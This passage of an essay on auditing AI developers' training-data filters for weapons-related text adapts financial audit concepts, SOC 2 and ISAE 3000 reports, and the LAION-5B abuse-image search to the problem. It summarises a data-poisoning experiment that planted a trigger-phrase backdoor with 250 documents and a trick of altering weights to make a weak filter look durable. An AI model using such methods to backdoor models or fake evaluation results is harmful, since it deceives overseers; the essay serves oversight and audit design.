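OpenSAFELY's division of work offers a partial remedy. Health record companies hold the data, NHS England approves the projects, and the Bennett Institute provides the software and checks the outputs. In an audit of AI training data, the developer would keep the corpus on its premises, and a government body would approve the auditors and their questions. An independent operator would control the machines during the audit, run the code, keep the log and decide what to release. The developer could object that a figure revealed a trade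 secret, but the operator would record the objection and decide whether to release the figure.

The operator could also pick public web pages at random from the crawls the developer says it used, and ask the developer for records showing whether each page was kept or removed. This would make it riskier for the developer to hide whole sources, but separate evidence would be needed to prove that the model was trained on this corpus.

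Such an operator would need skilled staff, and *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) describes staffing as a barrier to expanding secure research centres. Checking the outputs of a filter audit should take less work than checking ordinary research outputs, because the results might fit on one page. Output checkers would probably be easier to find than biologists who are qualified to judge the flagged papers, cleared to read them and not already working for the developer.

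## Financial audits: materiality and audit risk

An auditor working in a secure room might be allowed to take out one figure, such as an estimate that 12,500 hazardous documents remain among a billion. Someone still has to decide whether that is too many and how sure the auditor needs to be. Financial auditors make both decisions every time they sign off a company's accounts.

A large company makes millions of payments a year, so auditors don't examine every one. They test the company's own checks, examine a sample of transactions, confirm balances with banks and customers, and look closely at anything large or unusual. They give an opinion on whether the accounts as a whole are free of important errors. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which is a high level of confidence but not certainty.

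### Errors that matter by size or kind

Under the international standard ISA 320, an error or omission is "material" if it could reasonably be expected, alone or together with other errors, to change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, publishes the British version, *ISA (UK) 320* (2025).

Auditors usually start setting materiality by taking a percentage of a benchmark. The standard gives the examples of 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or spending for a non-profit. A manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of £100 million might therefore have a materiality of £5 million. Auditors can use their judgement to choose higher or lower percentages.

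Some errors matter because of their kind rather than their size. Investors might overlook a £1 million mistake in the value of a manufacturer's inventory but care a great deal about a hidden £50,000 payment to the chief executive's family. Auditors set lower thresholds for sensitive items such as executive pay and dealings with related parties. But the FRC accepts that it isn't practical to design tests that find every error that matters only because of its kind.

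That limitation is more serious for weapons text, because one complete laboratory protocol could be more dangerous than a thousand pages of textbook virology, and an audit designed to estimate totals could easily miss it.

Small errors can also add up to a material one, so auditors plan their tests around a lower figure, called performance materiality, which leaves room for errors they don't find. Suppose 1,000 hazardous documents would be material, and three teams check the web pages, the scientific papers and the midtraining data. If each team finds 400 and reports that its source is below the threshold, the corpus contains at least 1,200.

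Materiality also depends on who will use the audit. The FRC treats legislators and regulators as the main users of a public body's accounts, and they would probably be the main users of a filter audit too. A government body should therefore set the threshold, or at least approve it, before the auditor starts searching. A developer that could choose the threshold afterwards would be tempted to set it just above what the auditor found.

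### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor approves accounts containing a material error. *AS 1101*, a standard from the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies (the PCAOB), divides it into three parts. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material error before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it.

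The PCAOB calls audit risk a "function" of these parts and gives no equation. The accountants' society TSCPA describes the first two as a product in TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, and Fieldguide, an audit software company, gives the full formula that students learn:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. The auditor assumes that a material error is certain to arise (100% inherent risk) and that the company's checks have a 50% chance of missing it (50% control risk). Detection risk can then be at most 10%, because 100% × 50% × 10% = 5%, so the auditor needs tests with at least a 90% chance of catching a material error.

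In a filter audit, the material error would be a material amount of hazardous data left after filtering. Inherent risk is close to 100% for a corpus built from web pages and scientific papers. The filter is the developer's main check, so control risk is the chance that it left a material amount behind. This differs from the share of hazardous documents it missed, because a filter with 99% recall would still fail if the raw corpus held so much hazardous text that the missed 1% was material.

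The table shows how much the auditor's own search could miss, with an audit risk of 5% and illustrative figures for control risk.

| What the auditor learned about the filter | Control risk | Highest detection risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the developer withheld the code and logs | 100% | 5% |
| It works, but the logs have gaps | 50% | 10% |
| It did well on the auditor's secret test documents, and the logs are complete | 20% | 25% |

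An auditor therefore has less searching to do when a developer opens its filter to inspection. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

The formula can make audit risk look lower than it is. Detection risk has to be the chance of missing the documents that got past the filter, and those are likely to be the hardest to recognise, especially if the auditor's classifier misses the same kinds of document as the filter. An auditor who assumed a detection risk of 10% when it was really 60% would have an audit risk of 30%.

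Readers can also mistake the 5% for the share of clean opinions that are wrong. In 100 audits like the first example, 50 corpora would contain a material amount of hazardous data, and the auditor would miss it in five of them. If the auditor correctly passed the other 50, it would issue 55 clean opinions, of which five, or about 9%, would be wrong.

A classifier can scan a whole corpus, which removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample. But checking every item against the wrong criteria still leaves detection risk, as Fieldguide points out about financial records. Deliberate concealment is harder to allow for. Staff of the SEC, the American securities regulator, warn in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that auditors who concentrate on honest errors may overlook signs of fraud. If a developer hid a batch of papers, the auditor's estimate of detection risk would be meaningless.

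### The 250-document experiment

To set a threshold for a corpus, an auditor would want to know how much hazardous text a model needs to learn something dangerous. People often cite the figure of 250 documents, which comes from an experiment by AISI, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many malicious documents someone would have to slip into a corpus to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase.

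Each malicious document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the malicious documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned models to obey harmful requests. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

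This is good evidence that a percentage can be misleading. A developer could truthfully report that 99.9998% of its corpus was clean and still have a backdoored model.

But 250 is a poor estimate of how many virology papers a model could safely read. The malicious documents were all designed to teach one simple association. Papers on a dangerous virus contain many different facts, some of which may appear only once, and a model would have to combine them to be much help to an attacker. It might need far more than 250 papers, or fewer if it had already learned most of the subject from harmless biology. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of backdoors and leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more data.

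### How much text teaches a fact

Experiments on factual knowledge are more relevant, though most use small models and harmless facts. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes inserting invented facts into the training text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times a model had seen a fact. The paper also cites earlier work in which models memorised synthetic facts almost perfectly after about 1,000 exposures.

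When accuracy rises logarithmically with the number of exposures, a filter can remove most of the exposures and still leave most of the accuracy gain. Going from one exposure to 1,000 takes three tenfold steps, and each step adds about the same accuracy. A filter that removed 90% of the 1,000 exposures would leave 100 and undo only one step, so the model might keep about two-thirds of its gain.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a much sharper pattern. They trained models on a mix of invented biographies and ordinary web text, then asked for details such as a person's birthplace. A model with 410 million parameters remembered almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the mix, but scored 80% when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped below this threshold. One smaller model saw each biography about 3,000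 times and still learned almost none of them.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model reduces its errors most by learning general patterns in web text, so it doesn't store obscure biographies until they make up a large enough share of the training data. Larger models have more capacity, so they start to learn the biographies at a lower share. The invented facts in the other experiment may have shown a smoother curve because there were fewer of them to store.

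Hazardous text makes up a tiny fraction of any corpus, but a large model may still learn from it because the threshold falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues tested models of only up to 6.9 billion parameters, and they warn that a small model's results may not predict what a larger one learns from the same data. An auditor could train a small model on a filtered corpus, find that it knew no virology, and wrongly conclude that the developer's much larger model would know none either.

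Two studies tested imperfect filters. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. When even a small share of the Spanish text got past the filter, the models became noticeably better at Spanish. This result may not apply to filters in general, because even 1% of the Spanish text was about 7 million tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* deliberately added mistakes to its medical filter's labels and found that the first few did the most damage.

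It isn't clear whether larger models make the problem worse. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate filters, but they base this partly on the backdoor results. *Shaping capabilities* found that filtering worked better as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about one-thirtieth of the training computation to match the largest document-filtered model on medical text, and the gap was smaller for smaller models. Its researchers still suspect that much more capable models might learn from a few missed samples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists both the effect of scale and the amount of data a dangerous capability requires as unanswered questions.

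### Documents, topics or measured capability

None of this work provides a materiality threshold that an auditor could use. The 5% of profit that accountants use didn't come from an experiment either, but a convention can be useful if everyone knows what it is. Deciding what to count is harder than setting the threshold.

A limit on the number of hazardous documents is the easiest to audit. The auditor estimates how many remain and compares the total with the limit, say 1,000. But a document could be a single paragraph or a whole textbook, and 1,000 papers on 500 subjects would probably teach a model less than 1,000 papers on one. Gu and colleagues' results support this, since their models learned more when the same share of text covered fewer people and repeated each fact more often.

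Setting a separate limit for each topic deals with that problem. A government body could allow several thousand documents on general virology, a few dozen on methods for altering a dangerous virus, and none that contain a complete protocol. Accountants similarly set lower thresholds for executive pay. The auditor would need more expert readers, and the list of topics would itself be an information hazard. Text near a topic's boundary is also hard to handle. In another experiment by Shilov and colleagues, removing Wikipedia's biology articles left a model with some knowledge of biology, and also removing articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment left it with less.

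The third option is to measure what the model can do. This is closest to what governments care about, and it reflects protections that a count of documents would miss. Glarou and Jaggi trained two models on the same filtered corpus but regularly pushed one of them away from medical knowledge during pretraining. Under a limit on documents, the two models would have counted as equally safe, but the one pushed away from medical knowledge needed about 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model.

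A low capability score doesn't prove that the filter worked, and the auditor gets it only after the expensive training is over. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes another weakness in measuring capability, using models from *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers changed some of the unfiltered model's weights without changing its answers. The altered model then relearned the removed subject more slowly than the filtered model did. A developer could use the same trick to make a weak filter look durable.

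Topic limits seem the best basis for an audit of the data, with capability tests as a check on whether the limits are strict enough. If a model passed the audit but did well on tests of hazardous virology, the government body could lower the limits for the next audit. The auditor should report the estimated count for each group of topics along with the verdict, so that later researchers can compare the counts with what the model knows.

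### Enron and the rules on independence

An auditor also has to be willing to report the material errors it finds. Companies usually pay their own auditors, which can make the auditors less willing to do so, as the collapse of the American energy company Enron showed.

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after using off-the-books partnerships to hide debt and inflate its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts for years. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen far more than the audit fee.

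Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress that the firm had proposed $51 million of corrections to Enron's 1997 accounts. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen approved the accounts because it judged the amount immaterial. The corrections came to almost half of the $105 million profit Enron reported that year. But Andersen had compared them with a larger "normalized" profit that left out unusual items, and they were less than 8% of that figure.

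The FRC's standard allows this adjustment to profit when a year is exceptional. A developer could make a similar choice by comparing its residual hazardous data with the whole corpus. The 12,500 documents in the earlier example are 0.00125% of a billion, which sounds negligible whatever they contain.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the PCAOB to inspect and discipline auditors, who had largely policed themselves. It also tackled three threats to independence:

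- **Fees.** A committee of independent directors, not the company's managers, hires the auditor and sets its pay.
- **Self-review.** Auditors may not keep an audit client's books or design its financial systems, because they would end up checking their own work.
- **Familiarity.** The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years.

Britain goes further on the last point by requiring large listed companies to change their audit firm at least every 20 years. But in both countries the company still pays for its own audit.

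The self-review rule would transfer easily to AI, but rotation would be harder, because few people are qualified to do the work. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to stay for several years at the higher levels of assurance they define, since it takes time to learn how a company works. Changing the person in charge while keeping the same audit organisation would be a reasonable compromise.

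Auditors' dependence on client fees could be a bigger problem than in accounting. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. A leading developer could easily afford that, but a small non-profit auditor might depend on the fee for much of its income. They list alternatives to payment by the developer, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence about how well they work. For weapons filters, a levy looks more promising than insurance, because an insurer might refuse to cover a mass-casualty attack.

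Letting the developer's own staff do the checking would be worse. According to Brundage and colleagues, Boeing came to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, before two crashes killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the American aviation regulator, but in an internal survey 39% reported undue pressure from management. Congress limited such self-certification in 2020.

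### When an auditor may break confidence

Companies give auditors access to their financial records partly because auditors must keep what they learn confidential. The international code of ethics for accountants forbids them to disclose a client's confidential information or use it for their own gain. They may disclose it if the client agrees, the law requires it, or they have a professional duty or right to do so. Since 2017 the code has also let them report suspected law-breaking to the authorities when the public interest justifies it. In Britain, auditors must report suspected money laundering, and it can be a crime to warn the client.

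Most of these exceptions wouldn't help someone auditing a weapons filter, because a developer that leaves hazardous papers in its corpus may not be breaking any law. The contract or statute behind the audit would need its own exceptions. The most important would let the auditor tell a named government body if the developer was about to release a model after failing the audit.

Another exception should cover dangerous documents that are still online. If an auditor finds a complete protocol on an obscure website, the danger extends well beyond one developer, because anyone can read the page and other developers' crawlers can collect it. The auditor should be free to report the address to the government immediately, without saying whose corpus it came from.

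## Controls reports: SOC 2 and ISAE 3000

Accounting firms also check claims that have nothing to do with money. For example, a company that stores data for other businesses can hire one to test its security and write a report for customers, who never see the systems. The report covers the company's controls, the routines that prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second person to approve a change. An AI developer could commission a similar report on its filtering pipeline. Readers would learn whether the developer's staff had followed their own procedures, but perhaps very little about how much hazardous data remained.

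### The parts of an ISAE 3000 engagement

The main international standard for this work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the IAASB, which writes auditing standards for accountants around the world. It covers assurance on almost anything except past financial results, such as greenhouse gas emissions or compliance with a law. The table shows how the parts of an engagement apply to a weapons filter.

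| Part | Meaning | For a weapons filter |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever answers for the thing under review | The developer |
| Practitioner | Whoever reviews it | The auditor |
| Intended users | The people who will rely on the report | A regulator or business customers |
| Subject matter | The thing under review | The filtering pipeline and its results |
| Criteria | The benchmarks for judging it | A definition of hazardous data and a minimum recall |
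| Evidence | The information behind the conclusion | Code, logs, test results, interviews |
| Conclusion | A written opinion | Whether the developer's claim is free of material error |

In an "attestation" engagement, the developer would measure its filter's recall and the auditor would check the result. In a "direct" engagement, the auditor would measure the recall. The IAASB expects the evidence to be equally good either way, but a direct engagement seems better for a filter, because recall depends heavily on the test documents and the developer would choose them in an attestation engagement.

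The criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. Making them available is risky here because a full definition of hazardous biology could help an attacker. The auditor could name a government body as the intended user, share the full criteria only with that body, and let the developer publish a summary.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor must examine how the controls work and confirm that they exist by doing more than asking the staff responsible. The auditor must also test any control it relies on. The opinion is stated positively, for example that the developer's statement about its filter is "in all material respects, fairly stated". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, sometimes mostly questions and analysis, and reports that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the statement is wrong. The auditor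 must still investigate further if something looks wrong. Under ISAE 3000, limited assurance is a level of work that both sides agree on at the start, whereas Huawei's Oversight Board used the term as a criticism.

An auditor can't give a clean conclusion if the developer withholds evidence that could matter, or if that evidence no longer exists because of the developer's own document retention policy. A developer that had deleted everything its filter rejected would therefore struggle to get a clean conclusion about the filter's precision.

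### What a SOC 2 report contains

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is the American report that technology companies most often show their customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules, and its *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) contains the criteria for the five categories named in the title. A filter would fit best under processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately.

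A Type 1 report covers a company's description of its system and the design of its controls. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017). *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the contents of a Type 2 report as management's description of the system, management's written claim that the controls worked throughout a stated period, and the auditor's opinion, tests and results. If a test shows that a control failed, the auditor records an exception. The overall opinion can still be clean, so readers need to check the exceptions too.

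SOC 2 reports go only to people who understand the system and its risks, such as customers, business partners and regulators. The AICPA also has a cybersecurity report for general readers, which includes the auditor's opinion but doesn't have to list the tests. A developer could publish a short report like this about its filter and give the full version to a regulator.

Management can also "carve out" a contractor that runs part of the system, which leaves the contractor's controls outside the report. A developer that bought pre-filtered scientific papers could exclude the supplier's filter this way. Management can't do this in the cybersecurity report, because it is responsible for every control in the programme, whoever performs it. A report on a weapons filter should follow the same rule.

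A SOC 2 auditor judges controls against the company's commitments to its customers and the requirements it sets for its system. A developer that never mentions filtering in either could get a clean report without having a filter. ISAE 3000 suits a filtering audit better because the auditor can start from the developer's claim about filtering.

### Five controls for a filtering pipeline

If a developer spends six months preparing data for a new model and wants a report on that period, its management might write these five control statements. The figures are illustrative.

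| Control | The auditor's test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every source passes the filter before mixing, at every training stage. | Match every file in the training mixes to the filter's logs, and trace any file without an entry. | File lists, mix settings, filter logs |
| 2. A named safety manager approves any change to the threshold, keyword list or classifier before it takes effect. | List every change in the code's history, check that approval came first, and compare the approved settings with those each run used. | Code history, approval records, run settings |
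| 3. Before each filtering run, the safety team measures recall on secret test documents and stops the run if recall is below 95%. | Repeat the measurement, and look for runs that went ahead after a low score. | Test documents, scores, records of stopped runs |
| 4. Each month, two biologists read 500 random documents that the filter passed and report any hazardous ones. | Draw the sample again with the same code, have the auditor's own biologist reread part of it, and follow each report to its outcome. | Sampling code, biologists' decisions, repair records |
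| 5. The developer keeps the raw data, rejected documents and filter versions for five years, and only approved staff can open the rejected documents. | Choose batches to restore and filter again, and compare the access log with the list of approved staff. | Archive, rerun results, access log, staff list |

The auditor can test the first control by computer, without sampling. Suppose the mixes contain 2,000 files and three have no filter log, all from a late batch of scientific papers. The auditor would record an exception, and management might reply that it has since filtered the three files. Although they are a small share of the total, they could hold most of the hazardous virology in the corpus, so the auditor would have to consider the kind of failure when judging whether it was material.

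Checking approvals takes longer, and an auditor might look at only a sample. If the developer made hundreds of changes and the auditor found proper approval for all 25 it checked, up to 11% of the changes could still have lacked approval, at 95% confidence. If nobody changed anything during the six months, the auditor couldn't test whether the control worked.

### What a clean report would miss

All five controls could work perfectly while the filter missed many hazardous documents. The safety manager could properly approve a threshold that was far too high. The filter could score 95% on the secret test documents and do much worse on real web pages, especially if a language model had written those documents, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic.

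The biologists' monthly reading is even weaker than it sounds. If one document in 80,000 is hazardous, as in the earlier example of 12,500 in a billion, a random sample of 500 has less than a 1% chance of containing one, so the biologists could read every sample correctly for six months and find nothing. An auditor is supposed to judge a control's design as well as its operation and should object to this one, but an accountant without training in statistics or biology might not notice the problem.

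Management also chooses what the report covers. The AICPA allows auditors to apply its criteria to a whole company, a division, a single function or one type of information. A developer could get an accurate report that covers its filtering of web pages but omits scientific papers and midtraining data. It could also choose a reporting period that ends before the last batch of data arrives. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the measures and criteria rather than check only those the company has picked. For a weapons filter, a government body could set a minimum list of controls, require the report to cover every training stage, and add a recall test on real documents.

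A controls report could still reveal the mistakes that seem most likely, such as a source that was never filtered or a threshold someone changed to save time. The auditor could also test the first two controls without reading any dangerous text.

### The Delve allegations

These benefits depend on the auditor actually doing the tests. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of faking much of this work (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer, who said their employer was a Delve customer, alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance and that accounting firms then signed them.

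The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to 494 draft SOC 2 reports. One oddly worded sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them. According to all 259 Type 2 reports, the audited company had no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers during the period. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had described its own system. The writer also recalled that, during the sales call, Delve had cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and added a second certificate.

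Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said the posts relied on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve also said independent auditors issue the opinions.

Shared wording alone doesn't prove fraud, because companies with similar systems can reasonably start from the same template. The identical test results are much harder to explain, since it would be remarkable if none of 259 companies had lost a customer or replaced a key employee. But the accuser is anonymous, and the leaked files were drafts. The accuser compared some of them with the final reports and found that only the signature had changed.

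Someone found the pattern by comparing hundreds of reports side by side, which a customer who receives one confidential report cannot do. If several AI developers commissioned reports on their filters, a regulator should receive all of them in full, partly so that it could notice copied tests and results.

### How the accounting profession has responded

Before the Delve allegations, some accountants had complained about hasty SOC 2 work. In *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026), members of the AICPA's working group described software vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours. Most vendors can't sign the reports because they aren't accounting firms, so they refer customers to firms that will. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said some firms' reports were identical except for the client's logo. Vendors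 say their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more efficient, and the accountants agree that collecting evidence automatically can help.

The AICPA has since posted a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't name. It says it will act against members who broke professional standards and help refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. It does not appear to have announced any findings.

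The AICPA has also changed its advice on peer review, in which accounting firms check one another's work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonable, reviewers may compare about five engagements led by different partners. They should treat engagements with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests as failing to meet professional standards. This is a sensible response to copied reports, and comparing five engagements would probably have exposed the pattern that deepdelver describes. It would not detect that a carefully tested set of controls had left out recall.

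Pressure could also come from the companies that rely on these reports. In *Boardroom*, the compliance writer Matt Kelly (2026) urged company boards to question cheap SOC audits. But few customers of an AI developer would know what a good test of recall looks like.

### Certificates held by AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic list their SOC 2 reports on public "trust center" pages, along with certificates from independent bodies confirming that the companies meet standards written by ISO, the international standards organisation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes such reports and certificates as evidence for narrow technical claims. It found little sign that outside assurance extends to a developer's wider safety controls. No developer appears to have announced a controls report on a weapons filter. A confidential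 SOC 2 report could cover one, but customers usually want these reports as evidence that a supplier protects their data.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, comes closer to the subject. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The standard includes controls on where data comes from and how a company prepares it, so a certified company may well have procedures for its training data. But the standard doesn't set a minimum recall for a weapons filter. The audit firm Sensiba describes it as assurance about "high-level AI governance".

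Newer schemes focus on how AI products behave. A platform built by KPMG (2026) went through more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to trick it with hidden instructions, for AIUC-1, a certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The AICPA is piloting its own certificate for AI systems with the same company and expects to launch it fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Such tests can show whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous question, but they don't establish what its developer removed from the training data.

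The AICPA is also revising the criteria for SOC 2 and accepting comments until mid-January. KPMG expects the changes to cover AI. Anyone who wants these reports to cover training data could propose a criterion now, although it would apply only to developers that chose to include their data preparation in scope.

### A role for internal audit

An internal audit department checks a company's own controls and reports to its board. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers should consider having one, and that it could have broader and more continuous access than most outsiders. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must already assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risks, and an internal audit team could provide that assurance.

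Gomez and colleagues consider audits of models, of the systems around them and of the company's governance. A filter audit would involve all three, because auditors would need to check what the classifier catches, whether the logs are complete and who can change the threshold. The developer could employ the whole team, hire an outside firm, or have a chief auditor on staff work with outside specialists. The last option looks best for a filter, because few internal auditors can judge virology papers. Gomez and colleagues also suggest giving auditors different levels of access, so most of the team could check logs and approvals without opening the rejected documents.

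Internal auditors still work for the company they are checking. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that an in-house team may be less independent than an outside one, and cite earlier concerns about independence in fast-moving, founder-run companies. The board could also withhold a bad finding. An auditor working under ISAE 3000 would make this harder, because they must ask whether the company has an internal audit department and what its main findings were.

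The strongest argument for internal audit is that it can find problems sooner. An outside auditor who reports on a six-month period usually finishes after it ends, when training may already have begun. Internal auditors could match files to filter logs every week and find an unfiltered batch of papers before training starts.

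## Searching and sampling a corpus of trillions of tokens

A filter doesn't log the hazardous documents it misses, so a corpus can still hold thousands of them when the developer's logs are in order. Finding them requires searching the corpus itself, which is far too big to read. The best-known search of this kind was for child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion links to captioned web images. Developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

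### The search of LAION-5B

The non-profit LAION compiled the collection from Common Crawl and says it ran its own filters for illegal content before release. In September 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began checking for illegal content the filters had missed. He published the results that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.

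Thiel's main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces an image to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said he thought the service accepted five queries a second by default. At that rate, checking the whole collection would have taken 37 years. An outsider had sent the team some suspicious entries, and PhotoDNA matched none of them.

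Thiel started with the images most likely to show abuse, judging by their captions and the "unsafe" scores from LAION's own classifier. When an image matched known abuse material, he searched for the images most similar to it. In one segment of the data, 27 matches led to 2,773 more images to check, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. He also used a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn, which could detect abuse images that were not on any list of known material.

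The researchers could not legally view the suspected child abuse images they found. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they sent the links, without viewing the images, to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to examine such material and could rule out false alarms.

According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the team went through more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the collection. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the team found 3,226 suspected abuse images and that outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead. His "gut feeling" was that the true total could be two to five times what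 he had found.

LAION withdrew the collection immediately and released a cleaned version of 5.5 billion links in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared the original with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and calls that an upper limit on the suspected links in the original.

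About 1,100 of the matches came only from Thiel's list, so searching with only the two organisations' 16.2 million fingerprints would have missed roughly half of the total. Some of those 1,100 may have been false alarms, but the lists give no way to tell how many images all three missed.

Cleaning the collection created another risk, because anyone who compared the old and new versions could see which links were gone. Thiel worried that this would guide people to the material. LAION therefore also removed tens of millions of other links to make the illegal ones hard to pick out. A developer that let outsiders compare its raw and filtered text would likewise reveal which weapons papers it had removed.

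An auditor looking for weapons text could copy most of Thiel's method, including his search order. But the auditor would probably start with a much shorter list of known documents, and text is easy to reword.

### How a search index works

Reading the whole corpus for every search would be far too slow, so search tools build an index once and consult it each time. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) used an index that lists the documents in which each word appears. The study analysed ten public collections totalling more than 35 terabytes. About half of the documents in one of them, RedPajama, were duplicates, so an auditor who reports a count should say whether it includes copies.

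*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which is better suited to long phrases. The program sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. In the word "banana", for example, the two positions where "an" begins are next to each other in the list. To count a phrase, the program finds its first and last entries by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search. For 1.4 trillion tokens, each search takes about 40 steps.

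The drawback is that the index and the text together take up 7 bytes per token, or 70 terabytes for a corpus of ten trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the size by rearranging the text so that repeated characters cluster together and compress well. It also stores only one in every 32 entries of the suffix array and computes the others when needed. The resulting index is less than half the size of the original text, but it is slower to search. It is also impractical for finding documents that contain two phrases in different places, such as the name of a virus and the name of a technique, which an auditor might want to do.

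| Index | Text covered | Time to build | Time per search | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | 1.4 trillion tokens | 2 days on one machine | Under 0.02 seconds for a count | Exact phrases |
| Infini-gram mini | 46 terabytes | 50 days on one machine, or 19 hours on 75 | 0.4 to 25 seconds for a count | Exact phrases, including capital letters |
| Apertus index | 8.6 trillion tokens | 7,741 machine-hours, including trials and searches | Longer for longer phrases | Phrases, with gaps if wanted |
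| SoftMatcha 2 | 1.4 trillion tokens | 54 hours on one machine | Usually under 0.3 seconds | Phrases with similar words |

The third index covers more than half of the training data for Apertus, an open Swiss model. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues built it with ordinary search software and less than 0.1% of the computation used to train the model (*Getting Your Indices in a Row*, 2025). This makes it hard for a developer to argue that searching its corpus would cost too much. OpenAI's lawyers had a somewhat stronger case when they cited difficulty in September 2024, because the tools for corpora of that size were new. Xu and colleagues have since estimated that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte of text, would take 1,200 machine-days.

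Altemir Mariñas and colleagues also searched for 17 chemical terms connected with weapons. Nearly 3 million English documents contained at least one. Most were probably harmless, because several of the terms name chemicals with everyday uses. But some rare terms much more closely linked to weapons appeared often in other languages, so a filter or audit that used only English keywords would miss those documents.

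### Paraphrase, translation and bad scans

Exact search misses translations and paraphrases, and it can also miss a scanned copy in which the software misread a few letters.

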